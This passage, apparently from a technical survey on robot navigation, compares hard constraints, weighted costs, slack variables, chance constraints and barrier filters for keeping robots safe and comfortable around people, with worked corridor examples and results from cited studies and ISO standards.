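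Censi and colleagues reply that engineers should not make such choices alone. They want public debate and regulation to settle the important priorities for safety and liability, and would leave the rest to manufacturers. A ranking suits this process because people can read it and argue about it more easily than a list of weights. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and consider the order of the other groups open to discussion.

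This reply works better for cars than for robots indoors. Traffic law sets many of the rules for who gives way to whom, but a hospital corridor has few written rules. The right order of objectives can also change with the errand. A robot carrying clean sheets should probably put comfort above speed, but one carrying an emergency drug should not. The designer could write a separate ranking for each kind of errand, but the robot would then have to identify which one applies.

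## When hard constraints leave no action or cause bad behaviour

Hard constraints can leave a planner with no valid plan, whereas a planner that ranks its objectives can always choose the least bad plan. When the problem is infeasible, the solver returns an error instead of a command, but the robot must still do something within a fraction of a second. Hard constraints can also cause bad behaviour when the problem is solvable. For example, a robot may stand motionless in a hospital doorway while satisfying every constraint.

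### Why a planner finds no permitted action

*Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2025) distinguishes three causes of infeasibility. The distance limits in its controller take effect only when part of the robot comes too close to something. That part must then move away at no less than a set speed.

Sometimes no action by the robot can prevent contact, so rewriting the constraints would not help. Chen and colleagues call this inherent infeasibility. Their example is an obstacle moving towards a humanoid that other constraints already hold in place.

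Method infeasibility occurs when a safe action exists but the constraints rule it out. Suppose a robot's wrist must stay 5 cm away from two parallel shelves, and the gap between them leaves only 4 cm on each side. The limit for the upper shelf requires the wrist to move down and the limit for the lower shelf requires it to move up, so no velocity satisfies both, although the arm could slide out the way it came in. A designer could write a special rule for shelves, but Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance every arrangement of obstacles a robot will meet.

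Kinematic infeasibility occurs when the robot's joints cannot produce the motion a constraint requires. An extended arm can pull its hand away faster than a bent one, so if the left arm is extended and the right is bent, a minimum retreat speed that suits the left hand may be impossible for the right. Lowering the minimum for both hands would make the robot slow to react.

A planner can also fail to find a plan that meets every limit, even when one exists. In their fourth case study, Razzaq and colleagues asked for the shortest path through a narrow passage, with a cap on total exposure to a high-cost zone. In 100 runs of 30 s each, a standard planner found a permitted path in 11% of runs, while their constraint-aware planner found one in every run.

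The standard planner failed because it keeps only the shortest partial trajectory to each small region. Suppose a route may have an intrusion of at most 4. The robot can reach a doorway in 5 s with an intrusion of 3, or in 7 s with an intrusion of 1, and going through the doorway adds 2. A planner that keeps only the faster approach ends up with an intrusion of 5 and finds no solution, although the slower approach would have ended with 3. More planning time does not help because the planner has already discarded the slower approach. The constraint-aware planner keeps both approaches, which makes its search tree larger. A designer who mistakes this kind of failure for a real conflict may loosen a limit that the robot could have met.

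### A person walking towards the robot

The causes can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a person walks at 1 m/s straight towards a robot that must stay at least 0.5 m away, and the two are 1 m apart. The margin is 0.5 m, so with γ = 1 per second the barrier condition limits the closing speed to 0.5 m/s, and the robot must reverse at 0.5 m/s or faster. If it can reverse at only 0.3 m/s, it has no valid command, even though it is still outside the minimum distance.

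The problem became infeasible slightly earlier, when the margin fell below 0.7 m. A higher γ would delay this. With γ = 2 per second, the robot could stand still for now and would run out of valid commands at a margin of 0.35 m. But if the person keeps walking and the robot can only reverse, the distance shrinks by 0.7 m every second and the robot will break the limit whatever γ is.

Now suppose the robot can also move sideways at 1 m/s. If it stepped aside immediately, it would stay at least 0.71 m from the person. The filter still rejects this command, because the barrier condition limits only how fast the margin is shrinking at this instant, and a sideways step does not slow the approach at first. The same program fails here because of how the designer wrote the constraint.

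### How often the program fails

Such failures can be frequent. In Lu and colleagues' simulated crossings, the planner with a hard barrier over its whole lookahead found no solution at roughly one step in four at the lowest γ. A conflict at any predicted step makes the whole problem infeasible, even if the robot has a safe action now and the conflict is a second or two away. A shorter lookahead would remove some of these conflicts, but Lu and colleagues warn that a robot that plans less far ahead enters risky areas more often, which makes its later planning problems harder to solve.

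A robot can have fewer failures and still be less safe. In the same tests, the plain distance limit failed only 6.5 times per trip, less than half as often as the hard barrier, but led to far more collisions. Chen and colleagues saw something similar with a simple controller that ignored its constraints whenever they had no solution. It often faced fewer infeasible steps than the more careful controllers, because the simulated obstacles did not physically stop the robot and its arms could swing through them into open space.

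### Freezing

A robot can freeze even when nobody around it is moving. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) explains this with geometry. If the robot must stay a distance Ω from everyone, it cannot pass through any gap narrower than 2Ω. With Ω = 1 m, a row of people 1.8 m apart blocks the robot, although a robot half a metre wide could pass between them with about 40 cm to spare on each side.

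When people are moving, uncertainty about their future positions can close the gaps between them in the robot's plan. Suppose two people walk side by side, 2 m apart. The planner keeps the robot's centre 0.5 m from each of them and adds 0.3 m for every second it predicts ahead. The usable gap is 1 m wide now and 0.4 m wide in the prediction 1 s ahead, and it disappears after about 1.7 s. A robot that needs 2 s to get there treats the gap as closed, although it will probably be open when the robot arrives. *SICNav* (Samavi, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes this growth in uncertainty as the cause of freezing in planners that predict people's movements and then plan around them.

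More accurate predictions would shrink the added margins, but they would not always open a path. In a dense crowd, there may never be a wide enough gap unless people shift slightly to let the robot pass, as they do for one another. According to Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, the earliest papers on freezing argued that even perfect prediction would not solve the problem unless the planner also modelled this cooperation.

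Samavi and colleagues include cooperation in the prediction by having their planner calculate the robot's motion and people's reactions together. It assumes that each person follows the ORCA collision avoidance rules and responds to the robot's actions. The distance limits remain explicit constraints, but the set of plans that meet them changes because a predicted gap can now widen as the robot approaches. In their tests, the robot sometimes waited for others to pass and sometimes induced them to move out of its way.

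Whether this is safe depends on whether people make room. Samavi and colleagues note that pedestrians on a packed pavement may compete for space. Yao and colleagues trained a policy among people who avoided the robot, and it collided in almost half of its trips among people who did not. Even when people step aside, they are less comfortable because the robot relies partly on them to clear its path.

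*Frozone* instead tries to avoid freezing without relying on pedestrians to cooperate. It predicts where approaching pedestrians will be a short time later, draws a convex boundary around those positions, and turns the robot by the smallest angle that avoids the enclosed area. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues report more than 80% less freezing than with earlier methods in challenging scenarios. They designed the method for crowds of up to one person per square metre, and accept that above a certain density a robot can hardly avoid freezing without people's help.

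Soft constraints can cause much the same behaviour if their weights are high enough, as the frequent timeouts of Mundane's planner showed.

### Deadlock

In a deadlock, each robot waits for another to move. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, study robots whose corridors cross, where only one robot at a time may be within a conflict zone around the crossing. They define a deadlock as a state in which every robot has zero speed and zero commanded acceleration, and none has cleared the zone. No robot is breaking a limit, and because nothing changes between steps, the calculation gives the same result indefinitely. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou warn that making the robots brake, a common response to infeasibility, can cause a deadlock.

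Their remedy is to add a term to the cost function that expresses a preference about which robot should yield. For a pair of robots, this term is lower when one particular robot accelerates less than the other. The robots can still cross in the other order if circumstances change, because the preference is not a hard constraint. Rostomyan and colleagues prove that no deadlock can occur if each robot's own controller would accelerate from rest and at least one robot has precedence over all the others. The proof works because a stationary robot's acceleration has no immediate effect on the barrier. The cost alone then determines the commands, and the unequal preferences give at least one robot a positive acceleration.

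In simulations with two robots that started at equal distances from the crossing, swapping the preferences reversed the crossing order. When the robot with precedence broke down 10 m before the crossing, the other one went first. But if a robot breaks down inside the conflict zone, it blocks the crossing, and the other has to stop at the edge and wait regardless of the preferences.

The method also relies on a central program that commands every robot. When a robot meets a person at a doorway, the designer controls only the robot. A robot that always yields would avoid a standoff with one person, but it might wait a very long time at a busy door.

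### Oscillation and sudden movements

A robot can oscillate when moving to satisfy one constraint takes it further from satisfying another. Suppose it stands between two people who are 1.2 m apart. Every 0.2 s it checks whether anyone is within 0.7 m and, if so, moves directly away from the nearest person at 0.5 m/s. If it starts 0.55 m from the person on the left and 0.65 m from the person on the right, it moves 10 cm to the right. The person on the right is now nearer, so it moves 10 cm back, and the cycle repeats. Enforcing both distance limits at once stops the oscillation but leaves no valid command, as with the wrist between the shelves. The robot could escape by driving forward, off the line between the two people. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues treat endless oscillation as part of the freezing problem, so the reduction in freezing they report probably includes oscillation.

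A hard constraint can cause sudden movements because it may have no effect until the robot is close to breaking it. In the controller that Chen and colleagues used, the minimum retreat speed was 0.5 m/s, so a hand that reached the limit at 0.3 m/s had to change its velocity by 0.8 m/s at once. A barrier condition slows the approach in advance, but only if the robot can see the person coming. With a minimum distance of 0.5 m and γ = 1 per second, a robot travelling at 1 m/s has to slow to 0.2 m/s immediately if somebody steps out from behind a wall 0.7 m away.

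In *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, Paine, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm a late intervention can do. They tested small uncrewed boats that repeatedly crossed a circle about 64 m wide, meeting other boats on the way. Each boat's barrier filter assumed that every other vessel would manoeuvre in the most dangerous way possible. The table shows the results of 100,000 simulated encounters for each method. A near miss means two boats came within 10 m of each other, and a collision means they came within 3 m.

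| Method | Near misses | Collisions | Extra distance | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime traffic rules only | 929 | 34 | 3.6% | 22% |
| Barrier filter only | 174 | 0 | 25% | 24% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 5.4% | 21% |

The filter eliminated collisions, but on its own it sent the boats on long detours. In one river trial with only the filter, the largest boat made several sharp turns before turning around. When the boats also followed traffic rules, as preferences among other objectives, they slowed down early and let encounters resolve themselves, so the filter had less to correct. A robot indoors has different dynamics, but it would probably also benefit from a comfort cost that makes it give way before a hard limit takes effect.

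### Keeping the problem solvable

The ideal solution is to prevent infeasibility. A planner is recursively feasible if having a solution at one step guarantees that it will have one at the next. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) explains the usual way to achieve this, which is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, a set of states in which the robot can safely remain forever. For the corridor robot, this could mean standing still at a permitted distance from everyone. At the next step, the robot can follow the rest of its existing plan and then stand still for one more step. This may not be the best plan, but it meets every limit.

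The argument assumes that the world develops as predicted. If someone walks into the space the rest of the plan would use, the old plan fails and the guarantee no longer holds. The problem then tends to become infeasible just when the robot most needs a safe command. Robust versions of the method allow for disturbances, but the designer has to know in advance how large they can be. For people, a realistic bound is very large. If a person may walk at 1 m/s in any direction, a plan that is safe for 3 s has to keep the robot an extra 3 m away from them, which makes the robot freeze again.

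Guarantees are easier to obtain when all the agents are robots. Battocletti, Boskos and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems under Topological Constraints*, prove recursive feasibility for a team in which every robot runs the paper's controller. Pedestrians do not coordinate their plans with a robot in this way, so a robot among people also needs a fallback for when its planning problem has no solution.

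### Repeating the last command or braking

When the planner finds no solution, the simplest response is to repeat the last command. Lu and colleagues warn that this can be unpredictable and dangerous. A robot that drives at 1 m/s and finds no solution on five steps in a row, each 0.2 s long, travels a metre without checking for people. Following the rest of the last plan is better than repeating a single command, because that plan met every constraint when the robot made it. But the problem often becomes infeasible because people did something the robot had not predicted when it made that plan.

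When a planner finds no solution, braking is usually safer than setting the command to zero, because a robot that takes accelerations as commands keeps moving at the same speed when the command is zero. Lu and colleagues apply the brakes when their combined design finds no solution. With the acceleration-controlled robot, this happened 0.4 times per trip at the lowest γ and 1.2 times at the highest, so even the best of their planners would sometimes brake abruptly.

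But stopping is not always the best action. When the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, a stationary robot loses its half-metre margin in 0.5 s. If it reverses at 0.3 m/s, the margin lasts 0.7 s, which gives the person more time to notice and stop. The original program cannot produce this command because reversing at 0.3 m/s breaks the limit too. A robot that brakes may also stop in the middle of a doorway or surprise somebody walking close behind it.

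### Slack variables bring the weights back

With a slack variable, the program can compare actions that all break the limit. In the example of the approaching person, the closing speed may now be at most 0.5 m/s plus a slack s. Let u be the robot's forward speed, negative when it reverses, and suppose the planner originally asked for 0.5 m/s towards the person. The filter then minimises

(u − 0.5)² + w × s²

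where w is the penalty weight on the slack. The person's own speed is 1 m/s, so the closing speed is 1 + u and the smallest slack for a given command is u + 0.5.

| Slack weight w | Command | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | forward at 0.3 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 1 | stand still | 0.5 m/s |
| 4 or more | reverse at 0.3 m/s | 0.2 m/s |

The program always has a solution, but a low weight makes the robot continue towards the person. No weight can reduce the slack below 0.2 m/s, because the robot cannot reverse any faster. Rostomyan and colleagues prove that limited braking also makes some slack unavoidable for their robots, however high the penalty. They compensate by using a larger safety margin in the program than the robots need.

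The corridor robot shows the same return to weights. Suppose someone closes the detour, so plan C is no longer available, and the designer limits intrusion to 3. Plan A takes 10 s with an intrusion of 6, and plan B takes 13 s with an intrusion of 4. Neither meets the limit, so the hard problem has no solution. With a slack penalty, the cost becomes

cost = travel time + w × (intrusion above 3)

Plan A exceeds the limit by 3 and scores 10 + 3w. Plan B exceeds it by 1 and scores 13 + w. At w = 1, A has the lower score, 13 against 14, so the robot drives straight past the person. At w = 2.5, B has the lower score, 15.5 against 17.5. The plans tie at w = 1.5 s per unit of intrusion, the same weight at which they would tie in an ordinary weighted sum.

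A weight that works well when the limit can be met may therefore be worth rechecking for cases where it can't. With the detour open, any w above 2 makes the robot take C, as a hard limit of 3 would. This is the exact penalty effect, but it doesn't determine which violation is most acceptable when the detour is closed. Lu and colleagues estimated the threshold from a number of starting states and set their penalty to the largest value. The slack variables also slowed their planner, raising the average solution time from about 42 to 53 ms at the lowest γ.

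The form of the penalty can determine how a violation is divided between people. Suppose the robot has to pass between two people who are 1 m apart, and should stay 0.6 m from each. The two shortfalls add up to at least 0.2 m. A penalty on their sum is the same whether the robot passes 0.5 m from both people or 0.4 m from one and 0.6 m from the other. A penalty on the sum of their squares, or on the larger shortfall, is lowest midway between the two people. When no velocity is free of conflict, ORCA also minimises the largest violation, relaxing every limit between moving agents by the same amount until a velocity becomes available.

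Designers can also restrict where the slack applies. Paine and colleagues add it only to the constraints that make the problem infeasible, so that a conflict with one boat does not loosen the limit for the others. Their boats needed the slack when they started too close together or when wind and currents pushed them towards each other.

Breaking a softened limit does not always lead to a collision. Samavi and colleagues use a model of people's movements in which a positive slack means a collision could occur within, for example, 2 s. Everyone chooses a new velocity long before then, so there is usually time to avoid it.

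### Minimising the violation first

A designer can avoid choosing the weight w between safety and the task by solving two problems in sequence. The first finds the smallest possible slack and ignores the task. The second fixes the slack at that value and finds the permitted command closest to the planner's original command. In the example of the approaching person, the smallest slack is 0.2 m/s, so the robot reverses at 0.3 m/s. In the corridor with the closed detour, it takes plan B.

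Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that this method gives the same result as the hard constraints whenever those have a solution. The extra calculation need not delay the robot much, because the first problem depends only on the robot's current state and can be solved while the planner is working out its preferred command.

Because avoiding violations now has absolute priority, the method has the same main drawback as ranked rules. Without a tolerance on the slack, the planner will accept any delay to reduce intrusion even slightly.

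The robot may also never return to a state in which it can meet its limits. Suppose it is 0.2 m too close to someone in a tight corner, and the only way out passes even closer to them. Over the next five steps, staying put violates the limit by 0.2 m each time, a total of 1 m. Leaving violates it by 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 m, a total of 1.2 m. The first stage therefore keeps the robot in place at this step and every later one, so the robot is frozen even though softening has given it a valid command.

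Wabersich and Zeilinger solve this by changing the first stage so that the limits tighten gradually along the plan and the last predicted state has a barrier function with its own weight. If the violation on the last step counts ten times as much as the others in this example, staying scores 2.8 and leaving still scores 1.2, so the robot leaves. They prove that with a suitable design the total penalty falls from step to step, which brings the robot back to states where the original hard problem has a solution. The proof covers a region around those states and assumes an accurate model from then on. They demonstrate the method in simulation on a simple linear system and a vehicle.

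### A humanoid with hundreds of constraints

Chen and colleagues compared weighted slack with the two-stage method on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They represented its body by 19 spheres and gave every pair that might collide its own constraint. Each task had 29 pairs of body parts and between 5 and 50 obstacles, for a total of 124 to 979 pairs. The robot had to reach a series of target positions with its wrists while keeping 5 cm from obstacles and 1 cm between its own body parts. The eight tasks lasted 2,000 steps each, with obstacles fixed or moving and the robot's base fixed or free to move. The constraints were more likely to conflict when there were more obstacles, when the obstacles moved, and when the base was fixed.

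With a slack weight of 10, the weighted method often followed its targets more closely than the two-stage method but violated the constraints by more. Chen and colleagues then tried 54 weights, from 1 to 900,000, on every task. Low weights gave good tracking but large violations. As the weight rose, the violations shrank and tracking got worse, and in some tasks tracking kept getting worse after the violations had stopped shrinking. The best range of weights differed from task to task. In all eight tasks, the two-stage method achieved about as good a trade-off as the best weights did, without any tuning.

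This is good evidence that the two-stage method saves work, but weaker evidence that it makes better decisions. The comparison scored safety by how far each controller broke its constraints, which is very close to what the first stage minimises, so the two-stage method was almost certain to score well. On any single step, raising the slack weight also brings the weighted command closer to the two-stage one. The robot still tracked its targets well when avoiding violations took priority, which is the more useful finding.

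The method also still needs weights, because its first stage compares violations of different constraints. Chen and colleagues weighted all constraints equally, so a violation between the robot's two hands counted as much as the same violation between a hand and an obstacle. They suggest giving more weight to critical constraints, such as those on a powerful joint. The designer of a robot that works among people would presumably want to give more weight to avoiding a person than to avoiding a shelf.

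They also ran the two-stage method on a real G1. An operator wearing a headset deliberately made risky movements while using the robot's arms to handle objects inside a cabinet with a narrow opening. The controller kept the arms from hitting each other or the cabinet, although it had to relax some constraints to do so. Once it relaxes a constraint, the smallest violation available may still be a collision, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can no longer guarantee how far the robot will exceed the limit.

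## Deciding what should be a constraint and what a cost

Designers often divide the demands on a robot by a simple rule: safety goes in the constraints and comfort goes in the cost. The argument for the rule has four steps:

1. Some harms, such as knocking somebody over, may not be traded for speed.
2. A demand that may not be traded must be a limit, because a weighted cost trades everything it contains.
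3. Comfort comes in degrees and may be traded.
4. Therefore safety belongs in the constraints and comfort in the cost.

The opening claim is hard to dispute for serious injury, but safety also includes much smaller risks. A hospital robot carrying an emergency drug shouldn't wait ten minutes to eliminate any chance of brushing somebody's sleeve. The argument therefore supports hard constraints only on serious harm.

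Like a hard limit, a lexicographic ranking with injury at the top stops the planner from trading injury risk for time. So does a heavy enough penalty on the excess over a limit, as long as some plan meets the limit. An ordinary weight can also work if the possible time savings are small. No plan in the original corridor saves more than 5 s, so a collision penalty equal to an hour of travel time in effect forbids collisions there. The advantage of a limit is that it holds however much time the robot could save, and anyone can check afterwards whether it was met.

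Whether a robot may cause people discomfort in order to move faster is a moral judgement, and some social demands are as firm as any safety rule. The fact that discomfort comes in degrees affects how a designer should measure it, but doesn't show that the robot may trade it for speed. Injuries also come in degrees, from a bruise to a fracture, and that doesn't make it acceptable to injure someone to save time.

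### Why collision risk needs a number

A planner that banned every possible collision would have no permitted plan around people, and in practice the robot would freeze. Nobody can predict exactly where a person will walk, so any movement near people carries some chance of contact. Even standing still would violate the ban, because somebody may walk into the robot.

A chance constraint replaces the ban with a limit on probability:

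probability of contact ≤ ε

In the earlier passing example, the wall limits the robot's passing distance to 1.2 m, and passing at y metres adds y²/5 seconds. Suppose contact occurs when their centres are less than 0.5 m apart, and the person's sideways position follows a bell curve around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The robot then has to add a margin to the 0.5 m, and the margin grows as ε shrinks.

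| Permitted probability ε | Passing distance needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 m | 0.14 s |
| 1% | 0.97 m | 0.19 s |
| 0.1% | 1.12 m | 0.25 s |
| 0.01% | 1.24 m, so the robot takes the detour | 5 s |

The robot can move again, but somebody has to choose ε, and that choice determines how much delay is accepted to prevent a contact. Lowering ε from 0.1% to 0.01% adds 4.75 s to each encounter and prevents at most 9 contacts in 10,000 encounters, which is about an hour and a half of extra travel for each contact prevented. A designer who rejects the stricter level has decided that preventing a contact is not worth that much delay, even if the requirement doesn't include time.

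The units of ε matter too. If a robot meets 200 people a day and each encounter carries the full permitted risk, a limit of 1% per encounter allows two contacts a day on average, and a limit of 0.01% allows one every 50 days. The same percentage applied to each planning step, trip or year would allow very different numbers of contacts.

There is still a weaker argument for making safety a constraint and comfort a cost. People do trade safety against speed, but they can set the acceptable risk once, in advance, without time pressure. The robot then can't accept a higher risk when it is running late.

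A chance constraint also doesn't reward the robot for being safer than the limit requires. With ε at 0.1%, the corridor robot passes at 1.12 m. Moving out to 1.2 m would cut the probability of contact to about 0.02% and take only 0.04 s longer, but a planner that minimises only time will stay at 1.12 m. A sensible design therefore sets a limit on collision risk and adds a cost for whatever risk remains below it.

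### Setting the margin from past errors

The corridor calculation assumed a bell curve of known width. Real prediction errors may follow no such curve. Conformal prediction sets the margin from recorded errors instead, whatever their distribution. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, explain the method and use it in an MPC planner. For predictions one second ahead, it works like this:

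1. Run the prediction program on n recorded walks and measure how far each prediction was from the person's actual position.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a failure rate α and take the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Add that error to the distance at which robot and person would touch, and use the total as a hard limit around the predicted position.

With 99 recorded errors and α = 0.05, the rank is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.4 m, the robot keeps an extra 0.4 m from where it expects the person to be. If a new error comes from the same source as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error.

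This guarantee holds on average over all situations, not in each one. Suppose nine encounters in ten happen in open hallways, where the margin covers 99% of errors, and the rest happen at doorways, where it covers 59%. The average is 95%, but the robot is badly prepared for doorways, where people are hardest to avoid.

The promise also concerns one person at one moment. A plan has to be safe for everybody over its whole length, and the only general way to combine the individual guarantees is to add up the failure rates. For N people and T predicted steps, Huang and colleagues get

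probability that the plan is free of contact ≥ 1 − αNT

With ten people, five steps and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is −1.5, so the formula gives no guarantee. The true probability may still be high, because errors for the same person tend to occur together and most people are far from the robot. To guarantee 95% for the whole plan with this formula, the designer would need α = 0.001, which requires at least 999 recorded errors and produces much wider margins.

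People also react to the robot. Prediction errors recorded in a crowd without a robot may therefore underestimate those in a crowd with one, and a new plan may change how people move. Huang and colleagues' planner accounts for this by simulating people's reactions. It first makes a plan that ignores prediction errors, then simulates how people would respond to it, measures the prediction errors in the simulation, uses them to set the margins, and plans again. It usually runs this loop three times before the robot moves.

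They tested it in 100 simulated trips among ten people, with α = 0.05 and five-step forecasts. Coverage is the share of forecasts that stay within the margins for all five steps, and success means arriving without a collision. The theoretical guarantee of at least 75% coverage does not apply to these runs, because it assumes the robot carries out all five steps before replanning, and here it replanned after every step.

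| Source of the margins | Coverage | Success | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated crowds without a robot | 82% | 100% | 11.3 s |
| Simulated reactions to the current plan | 90% | 97% | 11.3 s |
| Recent errors, adjusted as the robot drives | 96% | 96% | 13.0 s |

In the table, better coverage did not bring more successful trips, though the differences in success are small enough to be due to chance. Coverage measures the quality of the forecasts rather than the robot's performance. Wide margins can leave the planner without a solution, in which case Huang and colleagues have the robot follow its last feasible plan. They acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if the robot follows that plan past the end of the forecast. The simulated people in the tests followed the same avoidance rules as those in the planner's own simulations, so real crowds would be a harder test.

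### Firm social demands and graded safety margins

The rule that safety is a constraint and comfort is a cost also misclassifies some requirements. The table sorts five of them by whether a gain elsewhere could justify violating them.

| Demand | Suitable form |
|---|---|
| Don't drive into anybody at walking speed | Limit on probability, ahead of all other limits |
| Leave some spare room beyond the distance needed to stop | Cost |
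| Don't block a wheelchair user's only ramp | Limit, but below the collision limit |
| Don't drive between two people who are talking | Cost |
| Don't hurt a hand while handing over a parcel | Limit on force and speed instead of distance |

Clearance beyond the robot's stopping distance increases safety by degrees. If the robot needs 0.5 m to stop, 0.8 m is somewhat safer than 0.7 m, but requiring 0.8 m everywhere would rule out doorways that the robot can use safely.

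Keeping the wheelchair ramp clear is a firm social demand. Most people can step around a badly parked robot, but a wheelchair user may have no other way into the building, and no time saved on a delivery makes up for that. A designer could ban stopping on the ramp, but the ban would have to give way to collision avoidance, because the robot must stop if a child runs in front of it there. If both limits were absolute, the robot would have no permitted action. A better rule is to keep the robot off the ramp until it detects that the far end is clear, which makes this conflict rarer.

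Driving between two people who are talking is rude, but they would probably prefer that to a robot waiting in front of them for five minutes. A high cost suits this case because the robot will drive between them only when the alternatives are worse.

Handing over the parcel is different because contact is part of the task. A minimum distance would make the handover impossible, and a penalty on closeness would make it slow without making it safe. Safety depends on how hard the robot can press or strike, which has a threshold that engineers can measure.

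### Where the standards draw the line

Safety standards for robots also distinguish between preventing contact and limiting its effects. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which covers the robots themselves in Part 1 and complete applications and robot cells in Part 2. The new editions of both parts, issued in February 2025 (ISO, 2025), incorporate ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate document on robots that work alongside people.

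IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists three types of collaboration in the new Part 2. In hand-guided control, a person moves the robot directly. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from people for its speed. Power and force limiting, the approach that suits the parcel example, allows contact but restricts how hard it can be. The new Part 1 also relaxes the control-system requirements for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, so how strict the standard is depends on how much harm a robot could do.

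For separation distances, the relevant standard is ISO 13855, in which ISO (2024) includes a clause on speed and separation control. The trade site Drives and Controls gives the current formula:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the minimum distance in millimetres, and may not be less than 100. K is the approach speed of a person or body part, and T is the time from detection until the hazard has stopped. D_DS allows for how far a person can reach before the sensor responds, and Z covers any further allowances.

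Suppose we apply this to the corridor robot, although it is not an industrial machine. It drives at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and brakes at 1 m/s², so T is 1.1 s. With K at 2,000 mm/s, the higher of the standard's two values, K × T is 2,200 mm. Allowing 100 mm for reach and 50 mm for measurement error gives S = 2,350 mm. This would be enough for a stationary hazard, but the robot also travels 600 mm while it reacts and brakes. Marvel and Norcross's *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* explains a separation equation for robot cells that includes this movement, which brings the total to 2,950 mm.

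An ordinary corridor is too narrow for anyone to pass a robot at that distance. But the required distance falls quickly as the robot slows down, reaching 0.79 m at 0.2 m/s. To pass somebody at 1.2 m, the robot would have to slow to about 0.37 m/s. Because the rule is a hard limit on a combination of speed and distance, the robot can usually comply by slowing down, whereas a fixed distance would have prevented it from passing people in the corridor at any speed.

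Delivery robots and other service robots come under ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. In June 2026, ISO was in the process of approving the final draft of a replacement. According to BSI, the British standards body, the first edition paid too little attention to the hazards of particular types of robot because the market for service robots was so young. The new draft covers personal and commercial robots and bases its safety requirements on the conditions under which robots and people touch. Because the standard addresses hazards, a robot could meet it and still make people uneasy.

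### Forbidden and expensive cells in navigation software

Common navigation software draws a similar line on its maps. In Nav2 and the older ROS navigation software, each cell of the costmap has a value from 0 to 255. A cell that contains an obstacle gets 254. A cell so close to an obstacle that the robot would certainly hit it, whichever way it faced, gets 253. The route planner treats both as forbidden. Further out, the value falls off smoothly:

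cell value = 252 × e^(−k(d − r))

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, r is the radius of the largest circle that fits inside the robot's outline, and k sets how steeply the value falls. With r = 0.25 m and k = 3 per metre, a cell 0.5 m from an obstacle has a value of 119, and one 1 m away has 27. The robot may drive through these cells, but the planner penalises routes that use them.

By default, the map represents people and cupboards the same way, as obstacles from the laser scan with a forbidden core and a graded area around it. Designers usually add personal space to the graded area. Raising a comfort weight can turn this cost into a constraint, because once the added values reach 253, the planner treats the personal space as solid and may find no route through a narrow hallway.

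The forbidden cells also mark where people are now, but people may have moved by the time the robot arrives. The map's hard limit therefore only keeps the robot from driving into things that stay put. The safety of people who are walking depends on frequent map updates and on the program that controls the robot's speed.

### A social cost proposes and a barrier corrects

Many recent designs apply social costs first and safety constraints second. A planner with social costs proposes a motion, and a separate program changes or rejects it if it is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues built such a system for groups of humanoid robots. It computes an acceleration for each robot from social forces, a predictive controller smooths it over the next 20 steps, and a barrier filter makes the smallest change needed to maintain a minimum separation. If the filter finds no solution, it commands the robots to stop.

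The tests used eight simulated scenes, including a lift, a hallway and a crowded room. In each scene, a remotely controlled robot stood in for a person and joined or disturbed the group. With the filter, the share of video frames with a collision fell from 1.15% to 0.18%, and the robots moved more smoothly.

The filter was much more effective against fixed obstacles than against the remote-controlled robot that represented a human, a difference those averages don't show. Without the filter, most of the collisions were with walls and other fixed obstacles, and the filter eliminated all of these. Collisions with the remote-controlled robot occurred in one scene, where they fell only from 1.72% of frames to 1.45%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the filter can't correct that robot's movements and treats it as stationary between updates.

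With the filter, the robots also intruded more often on the space in the middle of a conversation, in 1.76% of frames instead of 0.74%. The filter doesn't account for conversations, so it may push a robot into the middle of one to keep it away from a wall. Each scene had only one run per controller, so these figures could easily change with more tests.

In an online study, 40 people compared videos of the full system with videos of the social forces alone. They significantly preferred the full system on at least some questions in three of the eight scenes, and never significantly preferred the social forces alone. Zhang and colleagues call their filter a safety intervention and do not claim that it guarantees collision avoidance.

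*CoCoNav* uses a checking program instead of a barrier. An MPC planner first treats the conformal margins as soft penalties, so it always produces a plan. The program then tests the whole plan, treating the same margins as hard limits. If the plan fails, the program tests a small set of alternatives, such as holding still, slowing down or braking while turning. If none of those passes, the robot brakes to a stop. The program tests the braking too, and records that the robot had no certified action only if the braking fails.

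A comparison in a simulated crowd of eight people shows the contribution of each stage.

| Version | Travel time | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Very high penalties, no check | 46.8 s | 0.65 m |
| Soft penalties, no check | 26.8 s | 0.52 m |
| Soft penalties, then a check | 28.8 s | 0.56 m |

The check recovered about a third of the clearance lost with the softer penalties and added 2 s. The full system still collided in 20% of these trips, so a certified plan is not necessarily safe. The system also ran on a four-legged robot with a camera and a laser scanner, but its collision rate there was not measured.

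*CoCoNav* comes with a theorem about the share of time steps on which the robot is closer to somebody than it should be. Over a long run, that share is at most

δ + r + (share of steps with an untracked person) + (share of steps with no certified action)

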